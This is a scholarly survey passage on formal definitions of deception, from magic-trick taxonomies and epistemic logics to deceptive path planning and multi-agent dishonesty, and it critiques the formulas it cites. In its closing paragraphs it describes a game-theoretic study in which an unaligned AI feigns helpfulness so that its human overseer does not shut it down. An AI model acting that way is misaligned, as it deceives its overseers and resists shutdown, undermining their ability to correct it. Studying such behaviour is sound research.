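Bell and Whaley also write, "All SHOWING involves hiding, but HIDING almost never involves showing." Whaley's article makes the stronger claim, as the National Research Council summarises it, that every deception has a hiding part and a showing part, which gives nine possible pairs. Whaley sorted a long list of magic tricks into these nine types. The French Drop would combine masking (the palmed coin) with mimicking (the imitation of a real pass). When the council reported on this work, it was not yet known whether independent judges would sort the tricks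 the same way. Pappa and Dirie (2025), writing for cyber security practitioners, still take the scheme as the starting point for designing deceptions.

### Hiding and withholding

People can also miss the truth without anyone hiding it. If a knows that the coin lies heads up and covers it with a cup before b arrives, she hides the truth from him. If the coin is already covered and she just doesn't mention what she knows, she withholds the truth. Icard and Fervari take this distinction from the philosopher Thomas Carson, who holds that hiding requires an effective act of concealment and withholding does not.

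Other writers, including the National Research Council, treat withholding as a kind of dissimulation. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), a paper on defending computer networks, classifies a lie as simulation and a lie of omission as dissimulation.

The effect of withholding information depends on how the target reasons. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, compares two kinds of reasoner. One draws only conclusions that are certain to follow from what he has heard. If a speaker withholds something from him, he will miss some conclusions but won't draw any false ones as a result. The other also draws conclusions that normally hold. If he hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, he wrongly concludes that Tweety can fly.

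In an example from Caminada, someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend tells him that the newspaper predicts good weather. It does, but she knows that the paper's forecasts are poor and that the more reliable television forecast is for rain. The friend forms a false belief from a true statement because she left out the other things she knew.

In DLM, b reasons in the first way. His beliefs change only when an action happens, so silence cannot mislead him and can only leave him ignorant or leave an earlier mistake uncorrected.

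Icard and Fervari do not clearly distinguish hiding from withholding when they discuss their formula. They first describe palming as hiding, because the magician puts her hand between the coin and the audience. Later they introduce dissimulation as deception in which no action takes place, and present their formula as capturing withholding. They add that the French Drop is hiding, but would have been withholding if the magician had never revealed where the coin was. They conclude that DLM can distinguish the two.

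### The formula for simulation

Icard and Fervari define "a simulates ¬p to b" as follows:

- Sim_a ¬p := (B_a p ∧ ⟨tell−_a(¬p)⟩B_b ¬p) ∨ (o_a p ∧ ⟨show−_a(¬p)⟩o_b ¬p)

In the first half of the formula, which is verbal, a believes p, and if she tells b the opposite, he will believe it. In the second half, which is visual, a observes p, and if she shows b the opposite, he will observe it. The paper does not simplify the formula, but the definitions of the two actions make it easy to do so.

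For the verbal half:

1. Agent a can perform tell−_a(¬p) exactly when she believes p, since its precondition is B_a ¬¬p.
2. Afterwards, b considers possible only worlds where ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p was true. Telling changes no facts, so ¬p is still true in all of them, and b believes ¬p.
3. So ⟨tell−_a(¬p)⟩B_b ¬p is equivalent to B_a p, and so is the whole verbal half.

For the visual half:

1. Agent a can perform show−_a(¬p) exactly when p is true and she observes it.
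2. The action always makes o_b ¬p true.
3. So the visual half is equivalent to p ∧ o_a p.

Together these give:

- Sim_a ¬p is equivalent to B_a p ∨ (p ∧ o_a p).

The derivation uses the corrected precondition of show−. With the printed precondition, nobody could simulate visually, because agent a would have to observe both p and ¬p, which contradicts the axiom Obs.

Agent b no longer appears in the simplified formula, so if a believes that the coin lies heads up, she counts as simulating tails to b even if she never speaks to him. For example, the formula is true at the end of Peek, when she has only looked under the cup.

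Sim therefore describes at most what a *could* do, and it sometimes gets even that wrong. If b has seen the coin himself and a says "tails", b's beliefs become inconsistent and so include "tails", which the formula counts as success.

### The formula for dissimulation

The definition of "a dissimulates p to b" also has a verbal and a visual half:

- Dis_a p := (B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨tell+_a(p)⟩B_b ¬p) ∨ (o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨show+_a(p)⟩o_b ¬p)

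In the verbal half, a believes p, b believes ¬p, and a cannot truthfully tell b that p and leave him still believing ¬p. Icard and Fervari take the last clause to mean that no truthful telling has contributed to b's mistake, but the diamond in that clause describes the result of a possible next action, not what has already happened.

The verbal half can never be true:

1. Suppose that B_a p and B_b ¬p are both true. Since a believes p, she can perform tell+_a(p).
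2. After it, b keeps only his arrows to worlds where p ∧ B_a p was true.
3. He believed ¬p, so p was false at every world he considered possible. He therefore loses all his arrows.
4. With no accessible worlds he believes everything, including ¬p. So ⟨tell+_a(p)⟩B_b ¬p is true, and the third clause, which denies it, is false.

In the visual half, the third clause is always true. If a can perform show+_a(p), the action makes o_b ¬p false, and if she cannot, the diamond formula is false anyway. The clause therefore adds nothing, and the whole definition comes down to two atoms:

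- Dis_a p is equivalent to o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p.

So a dissimulates p to b exactly when she observes p and he observes ¬p. This fits some cases and not others.

| Case | a observes | b observes | Dis_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fake pass, with p as "the coin is in her left hand" | p | ¬p | true |
| Before the pass, with the coin in her closed left hand | p | neither | false |
| The coin lies tails up, b sees this, and a misreads it as heads (p) | p | ¬p | true |

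The second case is a clear example of masking, since the magician's fingers are between the coin and the audience. Dis is false because the formula requires b to observe the coin's absence, and he merely fails to observe the coin. Icard and Fervari's formula is therefore stricter than their informal account, which requires only that the target fail to observe the truth epistemically. The formula also excludes dazzling. For example, German intelligence knew that Patton's army was on the move but not which of the five it was, so it was uncertain rather than wrong.

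In the third case, nobody is hiding anything and b is right about the coin. The formula is true because observing p does not imply p.

Dis also cannot distinguish hiding from withholding. It becomes true when the magician completes the fake pass and stays true until she does something else. Whether she then opens her hand or leaves without opening it doesn't affect whether Dis is true when the pass ends.

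### Does simulation imply dissimulation?

Bell and Whaley's claim that all showing involves hiding has a counterpart in DLM. Icard and Fervari approach it through a proposition with two parts, both of which they prove (it is their Proposition 29):

- ⟨tell−_a(¬p)⟩B_b ¬p → ¬⟨tell+_a(p)⟩(B̂_b ⊤ ∧ B_b ¬p)
- ⟨show−_a(¬p)⟩o_b ¬p → ¬⟨show+_a(p)⟩o_b ¬p

B̂_b ⊤ means that b considers at least one world possible, so his beliefs are consistent. The first part then means that if a can make b believe ¬p by lying, she cannot leave him with consistent beliefs that include ¬p by truthfully telling him p.

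Both parts are valid because their right-hand sides are true in every model, not because of any connection between lying and hiding. After tell+_a(p), p holds at every world b considers possible, so b can believe ¬p only if there are no such worlds. After show+_a(p), b never observes ¬p. Both parts would therefore remain valid with any formula on the left-hand side.

From this proposition they draw the result they are after, Corollary 30:

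- (Sim_a ¬p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ o_b ¬p) → Dis_a p

In words, if a simulates ¬p, and b both believes and observes ¬p, then a dissimulates p. In the simplified formulas, Sim is true if a merely believes p, but Dis requires her to *observe* p, so we can look for a counterexample where a believes p without observing it.

Let agent a now be the magician's assistant, who is backstage and cannot see the performance. She knows the trick, so she believes the coin is still in the magician's left hand (l). A spectator, b, has just watched the fake pass.

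| World | Coin in left hand (l) | a observes | b observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, actual | yes | neither | ¬l | w | v |
| v | no | neither | ¬l | v | v |

Both agents' arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean, and nobody observes a proposition together with its negation, so this is a legitimate model of DLM. At w:

- B_a l is true, so Sim_a ¬l is true.
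- B_b ¬l and o_b ¬l are true.
- The verbal half of Dis_a l is false, as it always is. If the assistant told b that the coin was in the left hand, he would lose his only arrow.
- The visual half is false because o_a l is false.

The corollary therefore fails at w. It holds whenever a observes p, because Dis requires only o_a p and o_b ¬p. The failure comes from the verbal half, where Icard and Fervari use B̂_b ⊤ in the proposition but leave it out of the definition of Dis.

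Adding it there repairs the corollary. The third clause of the verbal half becomes ¬⟨tell+_a(p)⟩(B̂_b ⊤ ∧ B_b ¬p), which is always true, so the amended definition simplifies as follows:

- Dis′_a p is equivalent to (B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p) ∨ (o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p).

Suppose Sim_a ¬p, B_b ¬p and o_b ¬p are true. The first implies that a either believes p or observes it. If she believes it, the first half of Dis′ is true, because b believes ¬p. If she observes it, the second half is true, because b observes ¬p. So simulation implies dissimulation in every model.

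The amended formula makes the corollary true, but it does not describe an act of hiding, because the verbal half now amounts to disagreement. If one person thinks a shop is open and another thinks it is shut, each dissimulates his or her opinion to the other, even if they have never met and whichever of them is right.

### Expressing that someone was deceived

Sim and Dis both describe a single situation, but deceiving is something that happens between two situations. One remedy is to write a formula that compares them. Icard and Fervari do this in their worked examples. In one, b does not observe ¬p at first, and after a falsely shows it to him he does, although p is still true. Extending this to belief gives:

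- p ∧ o_a p ∧ ¬o_b ¬p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p ∧ ⟨show−_a(¬p)⟩(B̂_b ⊤ ∧ o_b ¬p ∧ B_b ¬p)

This requires that b not already be making the mistake beforehand and that his beliefs be consistent afterwards. When p is l, it is true at the start of the French Drop. It is false if b has already seen the coin in the left hand, because show−, as printed, then leaves him with no accessible worlds.

A comparison of this kind identifies a deception that would work, but it is true whether or not the magician goes ahead. To express that she *did*, the model needs a record. Let d be a new basic proposition, "the magician has made a fake pass", which is false at first. Give action e in show− a further postcondition that makes d true, and let f leave d as it was. After the pass, d is true at the actual world and false at the three worlds that b considers possible:

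- d ∧ B_a d ∧ B_b ¬d

The magician has made a fake pass and believes she has, while b believes she has not. This also fills one of the gaps in the model of the trick, since the language can now express b's mistaken belief about what happened.

A second record can separate hiding from withholding. Let c mean that a has done something to conceal the coin. Suppose a observes the coin in her left hand and b does not. She has hidden it from him if c is true, and only withheld it if c is false. This correctly classifies the closed fist as hiding.

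A modeller cannot establish from records alone that the act *caused* the target's mistake, because a spectator with his eyes shut may have decided beforehand that the coin was in the right hand. To establish causation, the modeller needs both the record and the comparison, or an explicit causal relation like the one in Sakama's later work.

### Deceptive path planning

In computer science, *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) formalises the same two strategies for a moving agent. In its example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five places, and an observer wants to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy must eventually arrive, so it cannot hide its destination for ever, but it can choose a route that reveals the destination as late as possible.

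Their observer has probabilities instead of accessible worlds. At each point on the route, he assigns a probability to every possible destination. Masters and Sardina then define:

- Simulation: some false destination is *more* likely than the real one.
- Dissimulation: some false destination is *at least as* likely as the real one.
- A truthful step: the real destination is more likely than any other.

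They measure simulation by how much more likely the leading false destination seems than the real one. They measure the ambiguity of dissimulation with Shannon's entropy, which is highest when all destinations are equally likely. Their printed formula, Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g), lacks the minus sign that entropy requires, so its value is lowest when the observer is most undecided.

The observer in their main analysis assumes that people do not take long detours. For each destination g, he compares the cheapest remaining journey with the cheapest journey from the start:

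- cost difference = (cost from here to g) − (cost from the start to g)

A destination is more likely when its difference is lower. He therefore needs to know only where the convoy started and where it is now, not the route it took.

Suppose the convoy has two possible destinations in open country, 8 km apart and each 10 km from the start. It has three simple options. It can drive straight to the real destination (10 km), drive to the false one first and then cross to the real one (18 km), or drive to the midpoint between them and then turn towards the real one (about 13.2 km).

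Halfway to the false destination, the convoy is 5 km from it and about 7.5 km from the real one. The cost differences are −5 for the false destination and about −2.5 for the real one, so the observer thinks the false one is likelier. On the middle route, the convoy is always equally far from both, so he can't tell which is real. The next table gives a probability for each case. The rule determines only which destination is likelier, so the unequal probabilities are illustrative.

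| Position | Real | False | Lead of false | Entropy (bits) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the false destination | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | simulation and dissimulation |
| On the middle route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | dissimulation only |
| Early on the direct route | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.97 | truthful |

The first row counts as dissimulation because the definition requires a probability that is at least as great, and a greater one meets that requirement. Masters and Sardina cite *Cheating* for this choice, which makes the implication that Icard and Fervari tried to prove true here by definition. The observer in the first row is fairly sure but wrong, while the observer in the third row is almost completely undecided, yet the step in that row counts as truthful. Entropy measures how unsure the observer is, regardless of which destination is real, so it does not correspond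 to the definition it accompanies.

Masters and Sardina also work out how long the deception can last. Let a be the cost from the start to the real destination, b the cost from the start to the false one, and c the cost between the two. The observer can be wrong or undecided only while the convoy is at least this far from the real destination:

- (c + a − b) / 2

In the example, this distance is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4 km. Once the convoy is closer than that, every step is truthful. Both deceptive routes stay deceptive until then, but the middle one is almost 5 km shorter.

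Tests on maps from video games gave a similar result. Masters and Sardina set 50 problems, each with three possible destinations besides the real one, and checked each path at several points before the final stretch, where deception is impossible. Two strategies were deceptive at every point checked. One went to a false destination first, and its paths were on average 74% longer than the shortest path. The other, a search that discarded every truthful step, produced paths only 15% longer than the shortest but needed far more computing time. Two forms of dissimulation that were quicker to compute produced paths about as short as the search did, but between 8% and 38% of their paths were truthful at any given checkpoint.

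A tenth of the way along, 78% of the ordinary shortest paths were deceptive by the definition, although the program that produced them was not designed to deceive. Every path is deceptive at its start, since the observer then has no reason to prefer the real destination. The definition describes the observer's state and not what the agent did to bring it about, as Sim and Dis also do, but it applies at every step, which makes it easy to see how the observer's probabilities change along the route.

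Masters and Sardina assume that the observer is rational and does not expect deception. A human observer would become suspicious when the convoy drove through the false destination without stopping, but their observer still favours that destination until the convoy is halfway to the real one. They expect an observer who watched the same agent repeatedly to adapt.

Later work relaxes several of their assumptions. Price, Pereira and colleagues, in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023), extend the problem from routes to plans of any kind. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) use reinforcement learning, arguing that existing methods require complete knowledge of the surroundings and must recompute after even small changes to the problem. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) considers observers who can interfere with the agent. *Receding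 Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) deals with several agents at once, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses an observer who learns from earlier encounters.

### Deception by doing nothing

All these agents deceive by moving or speaking. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story in which the deceiver seems to do neither. On 1 April 1925 he was in bed with flu, and his older brother Emile promised to deceive him that day as he had never been deceived before. Raymond waited all day, but nothing happened. At night Emile pointed out that Raymond had expected to be deceived and had not been, and concluded that he had therefore deceived him.

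Raymond lay awake over this. If he had not been deceived, he had not got what he expected, so he had been deceived. But if he *had* been deceived, he had got what he expected, so in what sense had he been deceived?

Icard, in *The Surprise Deception Paradox*, argues that there is no real paradox. He defines being deceived about ψ as a state in which ψ is true and one believes that it is false. Being deceived, without further qualification, is being deceived about something. Each half of Raymond's reasoning then has a flaw:

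- The first half starts from the assumption that he was not deceived. This leads to a contradiction, but the assumption is simply false, since he was wrong about what Emile would do.
- The second half moves from "he was right that he would be deceived" to "he was not deceived". This does not follow, because he could be right about that and wrong about something else, such as how it would happen.

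Icard attributes the mistake to a default inference. People who hear "I will deceive you" normally expect an act (deception by commission) and do not think of deception by omission. He models this with a plausibility ordering over four worlds, in which Emile deceives Raymond only by an act, only by omission, in both ways, or not at all. The actual world is the one with both, because the announcement misled Raymond about what was coming. When Raymond accepts a statement, he moves the worlds where it is true above all the others.

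1. Before the announcement, he finds all four worlds equally plausible.
2. After it, he moves "only by an act" to the top, and so has a false belief.
3. When Emile says at night that he did not deceive him, Raymond moves that world below the other three. He no longer knows whether he has been deceived at all.
4. When Emile reminds him what he expected, he sets aside "only by omission". This leaves "both" and "neither" as the most plausible.
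5. When Emile concludes that he deceived him, Raymond moves "both" to the top, and is right at last.

Raymond still considered the actual world possible in the morning, so a true announcement could not have misled him in van Ditmarsch's logic. It can mislead him here because the default makes another world more plausible.

Icard compares the story with the surprise examination paradox, in which a teacher announces that an exam will take place on a day when the pupils do not expect it. He argues that Emile's promise of a surprising deception should fail in principle, much as the teacher's announcement does in some versions of the puzzle. The promise succeeds only because Raymond assumes that the deception will be an act.

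The steps above work if "Emile deceives by an act" and "Emile deceives by omission" are basic propositions, but Icard's formal definitions of them cause difficulties. He writes [⇑φ]χ for "after Raymond accepts φ, χ is true". An act of commission leads to χ if [⇑φ]χ is true for some φ, and an omission leads to χ if [⇑φ]χ is true for *no* φ. Emile deceives Raymond about ψ by omission if an omission leads to Raymond being deceived about ψ.

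The phrase "for no φ" covers ⊤, the formula that is true everywhere. Accepting ⊤ moves no worlds, so it changes none of Raymond's beliefs. If he is already deceived about ψ, he is still deceived after accepting ⊤, so ⊤ is a φ of the kind the definition forbids. By this definition, Emile can deceive Raymond about ψ by omission only if Raymond is *not* deceived about ψ and would not become deceived about it by accepting any statement.

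The general definition of deception by omission is also flawed, because it requires only that some such ψ exist, and a contradiction always qualifies. A contradiction is never true, so nobody can be deceived about it in Icard's sense, and no φ leads to that result. Under this definition, Emile therefore deceives Raymond by omission in every situation, and deceiving him "only by an act" is impossible. The definition of deception by commission requires only that some statement would leave Raymond deceived, whether or not Emile makes it. Like Sim, it confuses what could happen with what did happen.

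A proposition about what Emile does avoids these problems. Let n mean "Emile plays a trick on Raymond between the announcement and bedtime," and let Bn mean that Raymond believes n. In the morning Raymond comes to believe n. Emile then does nothing, so n is false, and ¬n ∧ Bn is true at bedtime. By Icard's definition, Raymond is deceived about ¬n.

Emile's announcement in the morning led Raymond to believe that a trick was coming, and Emile's inaction made that belief false. Emile hid nothing, since Raymond could see all day that no trick had taken place, but he withheld the fact that none was coming. If Raymond had ignored the announcement and expected an ordinary day in bed, Emile's inaction would not have deceived him.

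## Belief-based definitions in philosophy and multi-agent systems

Emile Smullyan meant to deceive his brother, but the formula ¬n ∧ Bn would be just as true if he had forgotten his promise by lunchtime. Philosophers have usually made intention part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional version:

- To deceive someone is to cause him, intentionally, to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

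A deceiver doesn't have to say anything. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on a journey, in order to catch a thief. A deceiver can also mislead by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before.

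### Disputes over the traditional definition

"Deceive" is a success verb, unlike "lie", so a liar whom nobody believes has deceived nobody. A lie can also convince its target without deceiving him. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. By chance, the guards find the comrade there. The prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where the man was.

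Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. The Oxford English Dictionary defines deception as causing someone to believe what is false. A white object that looks red in a certain light can deceive people under that definition, and so can an honest speaker whose words are ambiguous. For example, if Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, she has deceived him under that definition. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive* is a standard reference, accept unintentional deception. Many others do not, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

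Another dispute is about what the deceiver must believe. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, when it is actually unsafe. Thomas Carson counts this as deception and requires only that the deceiver *not believe* what they get the target to believe. The condition derived earlier from Sakama's work on announcements has the same clause, ¬B_a ψ.

James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, also restricts the means of deception. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe in vampires by operating on his brain, or by getting him to read someone else's book that supposedly proves vampires exist. But he does deceive Ben if he wrote the book himself in order to convince him. Mahon therefore requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence for the false belief. Action models cannot express this condition because they do not record where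 a belief came from.

### Commission and omission

The traditional definition covers only cases where someone acquires a new false belief. Chisholm and Feehan recognise seven others. They distinguish deception by commission, in which the deceiver causes the result, from deception by omission, in which she allows it. They also distinguish positive deception, which leaves the target with a false belief, from negative deception, which leaves him without a true one. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

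| What happens to the target | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | |
| He acquires a false belief | packing a bag to fool a thief | letting him read that a chief executive resigned because of ill health, when you know that the company forced her out |
| He keeps a false belief | writing a letter from Santa Claus to a child who has begun to doubt | not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
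| **Negative** | | |
| He loses a true belief | distracting a forgetful person so that he forgets something for good | not preventing the distraction |
| He fails to gain a true belief | hiding the page of a newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | not mentioning the earthquake |

The last row contains the distinction between hiding and withholding. Bell and Whaley's masking would usually belong there too, under commission, because it keeps the target from noticing something.

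Mahon argues that negative deception is not deception. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga has a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

Omission raises a different difficulty. If allowing a false belief counts as deception even without intention or knowledge, each of us is deceiving millions of people, because we leave their mistakes uncorrected, usually without knowing about them. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition has this consequence unless "allow" already implies that one could have intervened and knew it. Requiring intention avoids the problem.

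### A logic of dishonesty

To express these definitions, a logic needs an operator for intention. Sakama and colleagues use three operators:

- B_a φ: agent a believes φ.
- I_a φ: agent a intends φ.
- C_ab φ: agent a communicates φ to agent b, in words or in some other way.

Arrows between worlds represent belief, intention and communication. Agent a intends φ if φ is true in every world compatible with her intentions. The arrows for belief meet the usual three conditions (they are serial, transitive and Euclidean). The arrows for intention and communication are serial, so nobody can intend or communicate a contradiction. Additional axioms make agents aware of their own intentions and communications, so a liar always believes she is lying.

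Three kinds of dishonesty then have short formulas:

| Act | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ | A salesman praises a product that he believes is poor. |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ | A consultant paid by the hour recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. |
| Withholding | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ | A job applicant does not mention his criminal record. |

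"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The conditions on belief are the same as in van Ditmarsch's definition of bluffing. The consultant doesn't care whether the client believes the advice, so the formula contains no intention. A salesman on commission who knows nothing about his products does care whether the customer believes him, and adding I_a B_b σ to the formula covers his case.

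The intention in the formula for lying is sometimes too specific. Suppose a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an informant. He tells the man, "There are no informants in my organisation." The boss can't expect the informant to believe this, but he wants the informant to believe that the boss believes it. For such cases, Sakama and colleagues replace I_a B_b σ with I_a B_b B_a σ.

A half-truth involves two sentences: σ, which the speaker says and believes, and δ, a falsehood that she wants the hearer to infer. The formula is the conjunction of these three lines:

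- C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ
- B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ
- ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ)

In their example, John wants Mary to marry him, so he tells her that he has a permanent job (σ). He does, but the company is almost bankrupt. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income (δ), which he believes is false.

Van Ditmarsch's update could not represent what a hearer infers from a speaker's choice of words. This formula includes an inference, but a limited one, because Mary must already believe that if John has a permanent job, he will have a stable income. That conditional is false, since he has the job and will not have the income. So if John is right about the facts and about Mary, she has ruled out the actual world before he speaks. In both logics, then, a true statement misleads a hearer who already has a false belief.

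The axioms imply that whenever a communicates σ and intends b to believe it, she is being sincere, lying or bullshitting. They also imply that anyone who lies that σ withholds ¬σ, and that anyone who tells a half-truth withholds the negation of the conclusion she wants the hearer to draw. But the formula for withholding does not distinguish it from hiding. An applicant who burns his court records and says nothing about them satisfies it, as does one who only keeps quiet.

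Sakama and colleagues also rank the acts. Under their maxims, a dishonest agent should not lie if bullshit would achieve her aim, should not lie or bullshit if withholding information would, and should not do any of the three if a half-truth would. The reasoning is partly moral and partly prudential, since an agent caught in a half-truth may keep more trust than one caught in a lie.

### One moment or two

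All these formulas describe a single moment, which causes a problem for half-truths. The clause ¬B_a B_b δ is there because John has no reason to mislead Mary if he thinks she already believes he will have a stable income. It should apply before he speaks, but in the formula it applies as he speaks, and Sakama and colleagues assume that the hearer receives a statement at the moment the speaker makes it. If John is confident that Mary believes what he is telling her, he may therefore already think she believes he will have a stable income, in which case the clause is false.

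1. He believes that she believes σ, so B_a B_b σ is true.
2. He also believes that she believes σ → δ, so by the logic of belief he believes that she believes δ.
3. This contradicts ¬B_a B_b δ.

Therefore, only a speaker who is unsure of being believed can tell a half-truth. If σ is a logical truth, the speaker cannot be unsure, because in this logic everyone believes every logical truth and believes that everyone else does. Such half-truths are impossible, although Sakama and colleagues write that they are consistent. The same problem affects their formula for lying with a further objective, such as getting a customer to buy something.

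They acknowledge that a temporal or dynamic logic would handle changes of belief better. In dynamic epistemic logic, the clause could refer to the model before the statement, and the hearer's new belief could refer to the model after it. DLM has both models but no operator for intention.

### Adding causation

None of the formulas for dishonesty requires b to believe anything. An earlier definition by Barry O'Neill adds b's belief, so that a deceives b about σ if a intends b to believe σ, a believes σ is false, and b believes σ (I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ). As Sakama and colleagues point out, this formula can be true even if b's belief has nothing to do with a. For example, a politician who intends voters to believe something she thinks is false would count as deceiving them even if they had all believed it since childhood and she had not yet spoken to them.

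They therefore sketch a causal connective, p ⇒ q, which means that q is a consequence of p and implies that both are true. Let LIE_ab(σ) be the formula for lying, WI_ab(σ) the one for withholding and HT_ab(σ, δ) the one for half-truths. Agent a then deceives b as follows:

- by lying: LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ
- by withholding: WI_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b ¬σ
- by a half-truth: HT_ab(σ, δ) ⇒ B_b δ

The formula for intentional bullshit is similar to the one for lying. The formula for withholding requires b to end up believing the opposite of what a withheld, so merely keeping b ignorant does not count. Mahon takes the same position.

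They introduce deception as causing a *false* belief, but their formulas do not require σ to be false for lying, or δ to be false for half-truths. Sartre's prisoner satisfies the formula for deception by lying, since he lied and the guards believed him as a result. Adding ¬σ to the formula would exclude him.

Sakama's later epistemic causal logic assigns one time to the utterance and a later time to the belief it causes, so it doesn't have to describe both at the same moment. It treats "b believes φ at time t" as an atom instead of defining it by accessible worlds, so the logical connections between beliefs must be specified separately. Sakama treats intentional deception as a special case of deception. He also defines self-deception and indirect deception, in which false information passes from person to person.

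Grégory Bonnet, Christopher Leturc, Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor connect deception with the target's choices. In their logical theory of influence, persuasion is a deliberate action by which one agent changes another's beliefs. Persuasive influence changes what the other agent chooses by changing what she believes. They use these notions to express different aspects of deception. The persuader's deliberate action provides the element of intention, and the link to choice explains why a deceiver would want the target to have a false belief.

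### Agents with a theory of mind

A program that plans a deception needs a way to predict what its target will believe. To model this, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built two software agents, a deceiver called Donald and an interrogator called Ivan. They define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Deception is therefore an attempt, and they define *successful* deception separately.

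Donald has a theory of mind, meaning a set of beliefs about what Ivan believes and how he reasons. In the main example:

- Donald believes that ψ and φ are both false.
- He wants Ivan to believe φ.
- He believes that Ivan accepts ψ → φ.
- Ivan does not know whether ψ is true, so he asks.

Donald simulates each possible answer and finds that, if Ivan believes him, Ivan will conclude φ from "ψ" but not from "not ψ". He therefore considers saying "ψ".

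Before trying to deceive Ivan, Donald estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in him, his own communication skill and his confidence in his theory of Ivan's mind. A cautious Donald attempts deception only if the result is at least 0.75, while a reckless one needs only 0.25. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75, and a credulous one only if it is at least 0.25. If his trust is below his threshold, Ivan believes the *opposite* of what Donald says.

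In the run Sarkadi and colleagues describe, Donald is cautious and Ivan is sceptical. Trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. Donald's estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, so he decides to be honest and says "not ψ". Ivan distrusts him, so he concludes that ψ is true, and therefore that φ is too. Ivan now has the false belief Donald wanted him to have, although Donald told the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception".

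This outcome is not rare in their model. Donald's estimate cannot exceed Ivan's trust, because Donald calculates it by multiplying that trust by numbers no greater than 1. If Donald is cautious and Ivan is sceptical, this leaves only three possibilities.

| Trust | Donald's estimate | Donald's answer | Ivan's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | below 0.75 | honest | φ (false) |
| 0.75 or more | below 0.75 | honest | no false belief |
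| 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | lie | φ (false) |

Ivan escapes only if he trusts Donald and Donald doubts his own abilities. If a cautious Donald lies, he always succeeds. A lie can fail only if Donald is reckless and Ivan is sceptical, with trust between 0.25 and 0.75.

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that sceptical agents can help to deceive themselves, but this depends on the rule that a distrustful Ivan believes the opposite of what he hears. Van Ditmarsch's sceptical listener keeps his earlier beliefs when he rejects an announcement. If Ivan did the same, he would still not know whether ψ was true, and Donald's honest answer would not mislead him.

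The result also doesn't fit easily with Sarkadi and colleagues' own conditions. They write that an outcome counts as deception only if the deceiver reasoned his way to the action that caused it. Donald reasoned about Ivan, but he answered honestly because he had given up on deceiving him. With a deeper theory of mind, he could have foreseen Ivan's distrust and told the truth in order to mislead him, as in the double bluff. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a joke, a traveller truthfully says he is going to Pinsk, and his companion accuses him of saying so to make him think the destination is Minsk. Sarkadi and colleagues leave such reasoning for later work.

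Sarkadi argues in *Deception* that any agent needs a theory of mind to deceive, though not to lie. This claim fits Donald's case, since his plan depends on what Ivan will infer. Chisholm and Feehan would disagree with Sarkadi, since they hold that people can deceive others without meaning to.

### Deception in games

Donald's designers wrote his beliefs and desires into the program. An agent that learns its strategy by trial and error has no beliefs or desires written into it, so other researchers have looked for definitions of deception that refer only to what agents do and what they would have done in other circumstances.

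Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, began with a definition that does not mention beliefs or intentions. Their games have a signaller S, a target T and some fact V that T may not be able to observe. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, S has an incentive to deceive T about V if:

- S influences T's decision, so that T would have decided differently if S had played some worse strategy;
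- S would have no such influence if T could observe V; and
- T would decide differently if T could observe V.

Their main example, in which all three conditions hold, has an AI system as S and a human as T. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's preferences. It chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both value staying on ten times as much. Both types therefore help, and the human leaves either type running. If she could see the AI's type, she would shut down an unaligned AI whatever it did.

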